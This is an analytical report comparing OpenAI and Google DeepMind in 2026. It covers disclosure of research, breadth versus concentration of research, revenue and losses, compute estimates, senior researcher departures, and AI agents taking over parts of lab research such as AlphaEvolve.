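In 2026, both labs released many mathematical results but disclosed little about how they got them. OpenAI disclosed the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of its hundreds of proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. Google published Cogentic's papers without an official announcement, and Google DeepMind posted its Cohen–Lenstra papers without the Lean code, which it promised to add soon.

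Papers have therefore become weak evidence of which lab has the better ideas, and counting them would now favour the lab with more work it is willing to let competitors read. In 2017 anyone could read about the transformer and judge it, but when Kavukcuoglu says that Gemini's architecture has changed twice in a year, nobody outside Google can check whether the changes were important. A six-month publication delay is also about as long as he says it takes for a chosen direction to produce results, so a method may be in a released model before its paper appears.

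### Breadth or concentration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has ten lines of research and each has an independent 2% chance of producing the next decisive advance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A lab that puts everything into one line does better only if ten times the resources raise that line's chance from 2% to more than 18%. Concentration is therefore the better strategy if a line of research needs to be very large before it works, while breadth is better if the first researchers on each line find most of what there is to find.

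Those who favour concentration can point to GPT-3, which worked because it was large enough. A lab that divides its chips among ten projects may never reach the necessary size on any of them. They can also point to mathematics, where general language models overtook Google DeepMind's specialised systems within a year. If the same happens in science and robotics, Google will have paid for separate systems to do what Gemini or GPT would have learned to do anyway. A concentrated lab also learns faster from its users, as Chen argued.

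The argument for breadth is that nobody knows where the next advance will come from. Few people in 2017 would have looked for it in translation research, which produced the transformer. Fry asked Kavukcuoglu whether AI agents, which are getting good at improving existing methods, could also find a fundamentally better one, as researchers did when they moved from older networks to the transformer. Kavukcuoglu believes they could but said he had not seen it yet. The quasi-Riemann proof fits his answer because it combines old ideas in a new way. If agents make existing methods easy to improve, every lab will soon have those improvements, and the advantage will go to a lab that has people looking for different methods.

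Google's broad research helps only if the ideas reach its products, and its record on that is mixed. Google and DeepMind invented much of what ChatGPT needed, but OpenAI built it. Kavukcuoglu has acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities have moved away from research on leading language models. That could protect the long-term work, because Hassabis now has time for it, or it could leave the exploratory teams with less influence over what goes into Gemini.

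The record since ChatGPT slightly favours OpenAI's approach. Reasoning models are the one advance that every competitor had to copy, while no lab has yet had to copy Genie or Gemini Robotics to stay competitive. But reasoning models began in 2023 as an uncertain side project within OpenAI's language research, so their success supports concentrating on one field while leaving room in it for odd ideas. It is doubtful that OpenAI still makes room for such ideas, given the reasons Tworek gave for leaving.

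## Money and computing power

OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, and investors supply most of the difference. Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, mainly from advertising revenue. Both labs spend much of their money on computing power. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, while Google owns its chips and designs most of them itself.

### A customer's dollar at OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. More than half now comes from businesses. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February, was on course in August to bring in $1 billion a year.

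OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. That is $1.09 lost for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

Compute is probably the largest of those costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. Spread evenly over the year, that is $1.25 for every dollar of third-quarter revenue. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and training. If the same split holds, OpenAI spent about 62 cents per dollar of revenue on serving users and the same amount on research and training, with only a small part of the latter going to final training runs.

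OpenAI's spending on computing power goes mainly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which own the data centres and rent them to OpenAI on long contracts. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including roughly $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. By February 2026 OpenAI was giving investors a lower target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Both figures depend on OpenAI's revenue continuing to grow very quickly.

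OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, at least for a while. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what OpenAI had expected. The company forecasts that it will use up $45 billion of cash this year. It has had trouble raising $20 billion, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted.

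OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon. A source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at this year's rate of spending. But OpenAI tripled its compute budget in a year, so its spending is unlikely to stay at that rate. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and still in the early stages of making money from the technology.

### Why reports of OpenAI's revenue differ

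Annualised revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a short period scaled up to a full year. The $10 billion quarter gives a run rate of $40 billion. A run rate of $50 billion implies about $4.2 billion in one month, which is possible because revenue rose during the quarter. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its figure, so outsiders do not know which period it uses.

In September several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, and a month later the figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to how sales through cloud companies are counted, not to lost business. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner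 sales. OpenAI had raised its figure to $70 billion for investors who wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis.

Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the lower number is a better guide to what OpenAI can spend on chips, because the partners keep the rest. It is unclear which sales make up the extra $20 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models, but has received nothing from those sales since the two companies renegotiated in April. If the $70 billion included those sales, it counted money that OpenAI does not receive.

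### An advertiser's dollar at Google

Alphabet took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter, and $96.3 billion of it came from the division that includes search and advertising. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). That profit is about four times OpenAI's revenue for the quarter.

Even Alphabet is now spending more cash than its operations generate. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts the company's capital spending (data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment) at a record $51.4 billion for the quarter. Operations generated about $42.3 billion in cash, so free cash flow, the amount left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, its second negative quarter in a row.

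Alphabet covered the gap by selling $12.4 billion of its own shares and $28.7 billion of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It plans to invest up to $205 billion in 2026, which would mean spending another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter. Its future commitments total $1.08 trillion, and some run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in the hours after it announced the results.

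Google DeepMind does not have to find its own investors, and in January Demis Hassabis told Axios that it felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions about earning money. That is an advantage over OpenAI, but DeepMind's budget depends on Sundar Pichai's priorities and ultimately on the patience of Alphabet's shareholders.

Alphabet does not publish Google DeepMind's budget. The closest item in its accounts is "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research but includes some legal, personnel and charitable costs. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion on research and development. Google probably got more compute for each dollar. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an hour on Google's newest TPU costs 44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia system, and Google does not have to pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI therefore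 considers it quite plausible that Google DeepMind had more compute for research than OpenAI did.

### Owning chips and getting to use them

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but Google DeepMind cannot use all of it. To compare the labs, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind, by that of Nvidia's H100. A TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

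At the end of 2025, by this measure, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, three-quarters of them in the form of TPUs. Epoch AI assumes that 69% were up and running, because companies need months to install new chips. That leaves 3.4 million. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute served Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies and also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half went to Google DeepMind's research and models:

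0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

This gives Google DeepMind about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate depends heavily on the two guesses, and the lab's share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
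| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company disclosed how much electrical power its chips could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into a number of chips, then checked that number using OpenAI's cloud bill and got a very similar figure, 1.64 million. The ranges for the two labs overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The estimates are also a year old, and both companies have spent heavily since.

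Each lab then has to divide its compute between users and researchers. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for research and training at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's very rough estimate for Google DeepMind is a million. Most of this compute goes to experiments, generating training data and models that the lab never releases. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. A lab at the frontier has many plausible ideas to test, and the ones that fail also use compute.

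OpenAI's 2025 models show that the size of the final training run can be misleading. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year and was worse at most things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period. OpenAI spent the extra money on finding better methods, mainly for reinforcement learning, that it could apply without a larger run.

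Neither lab regularly publishes how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier labs do so and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Gemini against Google Cloud

Google's researchers compete for TPUs with Google's paying customers, including Anthropic. In August 2026 Kan and colleagues, writing for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the customers had won. They wrote that the Gemini team and Google Cloud had fought over compute until the leadership change settled the dispute in favour of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud.

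Kan and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of all the TPUs it ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. Anthropic already rents hundreds of thousands of other TPUs, and Google has promised to rent many more to Anthropic and Meta. Kan and colleagues object especially to the terms. They describe Meta and SpaceX as renting out spare compute while keeping the option to take it back for their own researchers. Google, by contrast, signed long contracts that give Google DeepMind no prospect of getting the chips back.

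Google has a strong commercial reason to do this. Kan and colleagues estimate that Gemini was earning $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. They expect Google Cloud to be earning $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from TPU sales. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) also compares Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud, about $200 billion over five years from 2027, or $40 billion a year, with one analyst's estimate of about $15 billion for Gemini's sales to developers. A manager who allocated chips by expected revenue would give them to the cloud business.

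The argument for selling to outside customers is that the income pays for research. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, about twice the $5.4 billion Alphabet spent on its shared research and related costs in the first quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow is already negative, so without the cloud business it would have to borrow more or build less. Outside sales also spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so it also gains if Anthropic does well with Google's hardware.

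Who is right depends partly on whether Google is short of chips or money. If chip factories are already at full capacity, Google cannot use the income from a TPU to replace it until supply grows, and Anthropic has the TPU in the meantime. If Google can buy more chips, sales in 2026 help fund its research computers in 2028. Google probably faces both shortages, so it is giving up some research capacity now for more later.

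Google DeepMind could still get as many new TPUs as before, or more, even if Google sells a fifth of them. If Google doubled its output and sold a quarter of it, it would still keep one and a half times as many new chips as before. Alphabet also expected Google Cloud's share of its AI compute to rise only from about half in 2025 to just over half in 2026, though that figure presumably leaves out chips it sells outright. FutureSearch reports that Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in late July with its largest compute budget ever, days before Kan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab.

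Google Cloud has probably received a large share of Google's additional TPUs, but this did not leave Google's flagship model short of compute. Smaller experiments are more likely to have gone short. Kan and colleagues blame poor compute allocation for part of Google DeepMind's decline. A shortage for smaller experiments would weaken the wide exploration that Koray Kavukcuoglu's funnel depends on, and outsiders would not see the effect for a year or more.

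### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so unlike a chip count, it reflects how well a lab uses its chips. A lab with 500,000 chips has as much effective compute as a lab with a million if its methods are twice as efficient. But if the larger lab learns those methods, it has twice as much effective compute as the smaller one. A lab can copy an idea much faster than it can build a data centre, so an advantage in chips usually lasts longer than an advantage in methods.

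Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly efficiency improves. The work came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for it. The researchers used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its methods *b*:

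C = k ln F + b

To find *k*, the benefit of extra compute, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Three families of Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. They used this value to calculate *b* for every model whose training compute they knew. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A lab could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

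At that rate, methods become twice as efficient in a little under five months, so a lab with half its rival's chips can match its rival's effective compute if its methods are about five months ahead. OpenAI's physical compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so better methods may well have contributed more to its effective compute that year than new chips did.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families give rates of 4 and 5, the third gives 20, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the transformer's saving varied with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers, in which a design saves a factor of 1.1 on small training runs and 4 on runs 100,000 times larger. If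 the saving grows steadily in between, each doubling of compute raises that factor by about 8%. This makes little difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a large one for a university with far less compute.

Chips and methods are also less independent than they are in the formula. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so the compute a lab uses for research this year raises its efficiency next year. This restates an argument Ilya Sutskever made in 2017, and it means a lab's research compute matters more than the size of its largest training run.

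### Compute as a predictor

Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's first work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026, he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders rarely get such figures, and public estimates had mostly been too high. Kaplan attributed the difference to fast algorithmic progress.

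A run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with the compute Anthropic has. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 had all worked at 30% of that speed, they would have finished the run in about 40 hours, using well under 1% of what they could do in a year. No lab would devote every chip to one run, and slower 16-bit arithmetic would roughly double the time.

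The claim covers most of the models, not all of them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. According to a clarification from Anthropic cited in the same discussion, its figure includes reinforcement learning.

Disclosing its training compute makes Anthropic look efficient but helps its competitors, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged. He also supports regulating models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

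Kaplan's data also show that models with the same pretraining can differ a lot in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet made almost the same average error when predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149 because reinforcement learning more than made up for the difference in pretraining. The companies measure prediction error on different texts, so it can only be compared between models from the same lab.

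Compute still matters, and McCandlish still considers it an important foundation of AI research, 凤凰网 reports. The three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were also the clear leaders then, according to Kan and colleagues. But compute did not predict their rankings in 2026. Google DeepMind probably had more of it than Anthropic, yet by August Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth. Anthropic started 2026 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute but had the top-ranked public model for much of the year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lead over OpenAI of less than three months in methods was enough to offset that disadvantage.

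By the same conversion, OpenAI's estimated advantage over Google DeepMind equals less than three weeks of algorithmic progress. Because Google's allocation is uncertain, Google DeepMind could have been anywhere from four months behind to two and a half months ahead. These differences are too small to predict which lab will have the better model.

A much larger gap in compute could be hard to make up for with better methods. Both labs' compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. If Google DeepMind's quadrupled again in a year while OpenAI had to keep its own constant, OpenAI would need methods about nine months ahead of Google's to make up for it, and would have to find them with a quarter as much compute for experiments as Google had.

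## Senior researchers who leave, and what their leaving shows

OpenAI lost many of its best-known researchers in 2024 and 2025, and Google DeepMind lost several of its own in 2026. Such exits could weaken a lab, because the people who remain may build worse models. They could also be a warning sign, since senior researchers have seen their lab's unreleased models and plans and may leave because they expect it to fall behind.

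### Who left, and where they went

| Date | Researcher | Known for | Left | Joined or founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-leader of the superalignment team | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Co-founder, post-training of ChatGPT | OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
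| Mid-2025 | Shengjia Zhao, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai and others | Language and vision models | OpenAI | Meta |
| Early 2026 | David Silver | AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Co-inventor of the transformer, Gemini co-lead | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | John Jumper | AlphaFold | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
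| August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le, Sanjay Ghemawat | Gemini (Dean and Vinyals), Google Brain (Le), Google's computing systems (Ghemawat) | Google | Discovery Loop |

In under two months, Google lost Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work together. It had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his Character.AI team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. In his 5 August memo, Sundar Pichai named only Dean and Ghemawat as leaving, but their new company's website also listed Vinyals and Le as founders, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind shakeup*.

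Some researchers who leave later return. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 to help start Thinking Machines with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, left again in June and joined Google DeepMind in August. Lilian Weng, another Thinking Machines co-founder, went back to OpenAI in July. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that some of those returning in January had received "insane packages", and the magazine suggested that OpenAI's much larger supply of compute also attracted them.

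How much a departure reveals about a lab depends on the reason for it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies list, and that some expect AI to reduce the value of their skills soon. Alphabet is already listed and can't offer the same possible gain, so a researcher's leaving for those shares reveals little about Gemini. Leike complained on leaving OpenAI that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). His complaint is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it gives no reason to expect a weaker model. Not all exits are voluntary. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI parted ways with the three in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

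### Counting arrivals and departures

Lists of famous departures depend heavily on who compiles them and how. Keenable, which collects such moves automatically from press reports, has published three counts of researchers who went from OpenAI to Meta from 2025 onwards: 14 in *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), 12 in *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) and eight in *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026).

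*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a much broader count by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

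These figures cover different periods, and Google DeepMind's come from single quarters, which can be unusual. Zeki compiled its data before the third quarter of 2026 had ended and after a burst of exits in August. Google merged its two labs in the second quarter of 2023, so if Zeki counted any Google Brain staff as new hires, the starting ratio is too high. Some of the fall is also a return to normal, because DeepMind's staff had been exceptionally loyal. According to Fortune (2026), the lab once boasted that nobody ever left.

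The ratio also depends on how fast a lab is growing. If its staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *q* leaves, it has to hire *g* + *q*, so

hires per departure = (g + q)/q = 1 + g/q

If 10% of staff leave each year, a lab growing by 27% a year, Zeki's figure for Google DeepMind, has a ratio of hires to departures of 3.7, while one growing by 97%, the figure for OpenAI, has a ratio of 10.7. OpenAI's actual ratio is 5.7, so if it grew by 97% in 2025, it lost the equivalent of about 21% of the staff it had at the start of the year. By the same calculation, Anthropic lost about 7%.

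In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire measured loyalty more directly in *#2 AI Labs* by calculating how many employees hired at least two years earlier had stayed for two full years.

| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Growth in research staff per year (Zeki) | Stayed two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% | 78% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
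| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |

OpenAI kept 67% of its staff for two years, which means it lost about 18% a year, close to the 21% that Zeki's figures imply. Google DeepMind lost about 12% a year and Anthropic about 11%. So in 2025 Google DeepMind kept its staff better than OpenAI did, and OpenAI's higher ratio in Zeki's data came from faster hiring.

That may have changed in 2026, but Google denies it. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, Google said that fewer of its AI staff left in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted. Google's statement and Zeki's ratio could both be right if Google DeepMind is hiring more slowly.

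Two of Zeki's other findings sound worse than they are. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. The lab made two hires for every departure, so about 31 such specialists would have arrived for every 19 who left, a net gain rather than the net loss Nolan describes. Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left. That is about 11% a year since the paper came out in 2021, roughly the lab's usual rate. Losing Jumper, who led the project, matters more than the number who left.

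Of the people who left Google DeepMind over the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. These departures therefore helped Anthropic more than they helped OpenAI.

### How a departure can hurt

A lab's leaders sometimes have to decide whether to release a disappointing model, keep training it or start again. OpenAI reportedly faced this choice in 2026, when it released the gains from one pretrained model as GPT-5.5 and restarted GPT-6 on a larger one, according to FutureSearch. A wrong decision can waste months and a great deal of compute, and few people have practice making it. According to an Axios report on researchers moving between labs, top researchers have things that papers and code do not contain, including judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments.

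Researchers who leave also remember what failed. Labs rarely publish failed experiments, and they now hold back many successful ones, so hiring is one of the few ways to learn what a rival has tried. Someone who knows that a promising design stopped working at full scale can save a new employer from repeating the experiment. The law limits what they can share, since employees may take their skills with them but not trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI drew confidential information from job applicants.

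When Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, his old lab lost his judgement to its closest competitor. Dean's group has gone to Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate scientific research. Google has invested in it, and Google Cloud supplies its computing. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that even the best approach needs billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, so Discovery Loop is unlikely to train a rival to Gemini soon.

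One departure can also lead to others. Dean brought Vinyals to Google in 2013 and recruited him again for Discovery Loop. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic.

Low morale is harder to assess. Axios interviewed half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees for its report on the slump and concluded that poor morale was helping to delay models. Some blamed Google's deal with the Pentagon, which sources said often came up in exit interviews. Others were tired of feeling one step behind competitors, which suggests that late models were lowering morale as much as low morale was delaying models. Google disputed that morale had caused its models' shortcomings. The interviews are good evidence that some staff were unhappy, but the neglect of coding better explains the late models. Nobody has published a comparable measure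 of morale at OpenAI.

Discontent may affect the search for new methods more than it affects the next Gemini. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Stricter rules on publishing have added to the frustration. If the people who most want open-ended work are the most likely to leave, Google DeepMind will lose some of the breadth that is supposed to be its advantage. However, Zeki found that the lab was gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science.

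### Why a lab can lose famous people and keep winning

Very large teams build frontier models. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people. When a senior researcher leaves, the training code, data and records of past experiments stay with the company, and so do most of the engineers who know how to use them. A successful lab can also attract replacements, and a deputy may be as good as the person who left. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever, had already helped start OpenAI's work on reasoning models.

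OpenAI's results after its own researchers left support this view. Epoch AI lists eight models that set a new record on its capabilities index between April 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI made seven of them, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the other. OpenAI's records began about a year after Sutskever left and continued after Meta hired away OpenAI researchers, so any serious damage from these departures had time to show.

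The departures may still have done some damage. Mark Chen blamed OpenAI's weak pretraining in 2025 on its focus on reasoning, but Alec Radford's departure in December 2024 may also have contributed. Capability records also wouldn't show any harm to safety work, where OpenAI's losses have been heaviest. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company put safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026 as its head of safety left.

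### Frantzen's comparison of labs

Mike Frantzen tried to settle the question statistically, using 157 releases of frontier models and 171 personnel moves. He compared the models that labs in the same tier built after senior people left. FutureSearch reports that the labs with more senior departures went on to build better models than their peers. Frantzen argues that everyone recruits from the winners, and that a lab's lasting strength lies in its training system and in hundreds of mid-career people whom the press never names.

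That explanation is also the main reason for caution. If rivals recruit from the strongest labs, strength causes both the departures and the good models, and the two will go together even if every departure does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs in the same tier start level. The stronger would improve by 14 index points in a year if nobody left, and the weaker by 10. Each senior departure costs a lab 0.2 points. Rivals take ten people from the stronger lab and four from the weaker:

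- Stronger lab: 14 − (10 × 0.2) = 12 points
- Weaker lab: 10 − (4 × 0.2) = 9.2 points

The lab with more departures finishes 2.8 points ahead, even though it lost 2 points because of them. Comparing labs within a tier reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because labs in the same tier still differ. Larger labs also have more senior people to lose, and reporters are more likely to notice when someone leaves a famous lab. The 157 releases come from only a few companies, so one or two labs could produce the whole pattern.

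Leading labs do not always lose many people. Anthropic had the top-ranked public model for much of 2026, yet it lost few people in 2025 by both Zeki's and SignalFire's measures. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI, the maker of Grok, after SpaceX bought the company in February. xAI was not among the leading labs when the departures began. Some of those who left were laid off or fired, so the departures are poor evidence of whom rivals want, but they do show that heavy losses are not in themselves a sign of success.

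A better test would compare each lab's progress with its own earlier rate, or study departures that had nothing to do with how well the lab was doing. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang used the second approach in academic science. They found in 2010 that when a leading life scientist died unexpectedly, collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. Losing one outstanding person can therefore have a measurable but modest effect, and a company with thousands of staff may find it easier to make up for the loss than a small academic group would.

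Frantzen's result still counts against the common assumption that a lab losing famous people must be in decline, but it does not show that the losses were harmless.

### Gemini 4 after the exits

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, ten weeks after Dean and Vinyals left. FutureSearch notes that Argon entered the Artificial Analysis index in ninth place. By the end of the month, however, Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version of the index. In late November, Kan and colleagues said a third model, Gemini 4 Neon, was an impressive improvement but still overrated.

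Much of Gemini 4 was probably the work of the people who left, so its release doesn't show that Google could have done without them. Pretraining began in late July, about a month after Shazeer's departure and days before Dean's and Vinyals's. Google must have settled the basic design before then, given the lag of six or seven months between its choices and its results. The release does show that the remaining staff could finish a flagship model without any of the three technical leaders. That counts against the gloomiest predictions of August, but it is little evidence of how well the same staff will choose what to build next.

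Choices made after the August exits should begin to affect Google's models in February or March 2027. The full effect of the departures will be hard to judge until Google releases a Gemini generation planned mostly without Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals. That is unlikely before the autumn of 2027, because each generation draws on at least a year of research. Shazeer's influence at OpenAI could show from about the start of 2027, if his ideas take as long to reach products there as they would at Google.

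Even then, Google DeepMind will have a new leader, new hires and probably a different supply of chips. More of its leaders may also have left. In August FutureSearch forecast that one of the roughly 15 most senior people still there would leave by February 2027, with an 80% range of zero to four. If Google falls further behind OpenAI in late 2027, the exits will be one plausible cause among several. If it keeps pace, either the three leaders were replaceable or Google made up for losing them in some other way.

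## AI systems that do part of the labs' own research

Both labs now hand some of their research to AI agents, which write code and run experiments with limited supervision. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. A lab that was much better at this than its rival could extend its lead with every generation, and losing famous researchers would matter less.

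### The loop and who does each step

Koray Kavukcuoglu describes model development as a cycle, according to DeepTech深科技. Researchers explore new data, network designs and algorithms, test hypotheses in experiments, and use the results to choose which candidate models to train. Self-improvement would be complete if AI did all of this alone and the new model then began the next round. Kavukcuoglu acknowledges that Google has not reached that point. Neither has OpenAI, where people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

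| Step | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose a change | Suggests changes to a problem that someone has defined | Choose the problems and most of the directions |
| 2. Write the code | Writes much of it | Steer long tasks and write many of the hardest parts |
| 3. Run the experiment | Starts runs, watches them and fixes faults | Divide the chips between projects |
| 4. Score the result | Runs tests and analyses the output | Decide what the tests should measure |
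| 5. Keep what works | Drops weak versions when a score settles the matter | Judge which gains will hold at full scale |
| 6. Train the next model | Monitors the run | Decide when to start, stop and release |

AI has taken over the most work in the middle of the research cycle, particularly in programming. DeepTech reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its internal codebase.

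### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and it remains the best-documented case of an AI system improving a lab's own tools. It works like this:

1. An engineer supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and asks Gemini to change their code.
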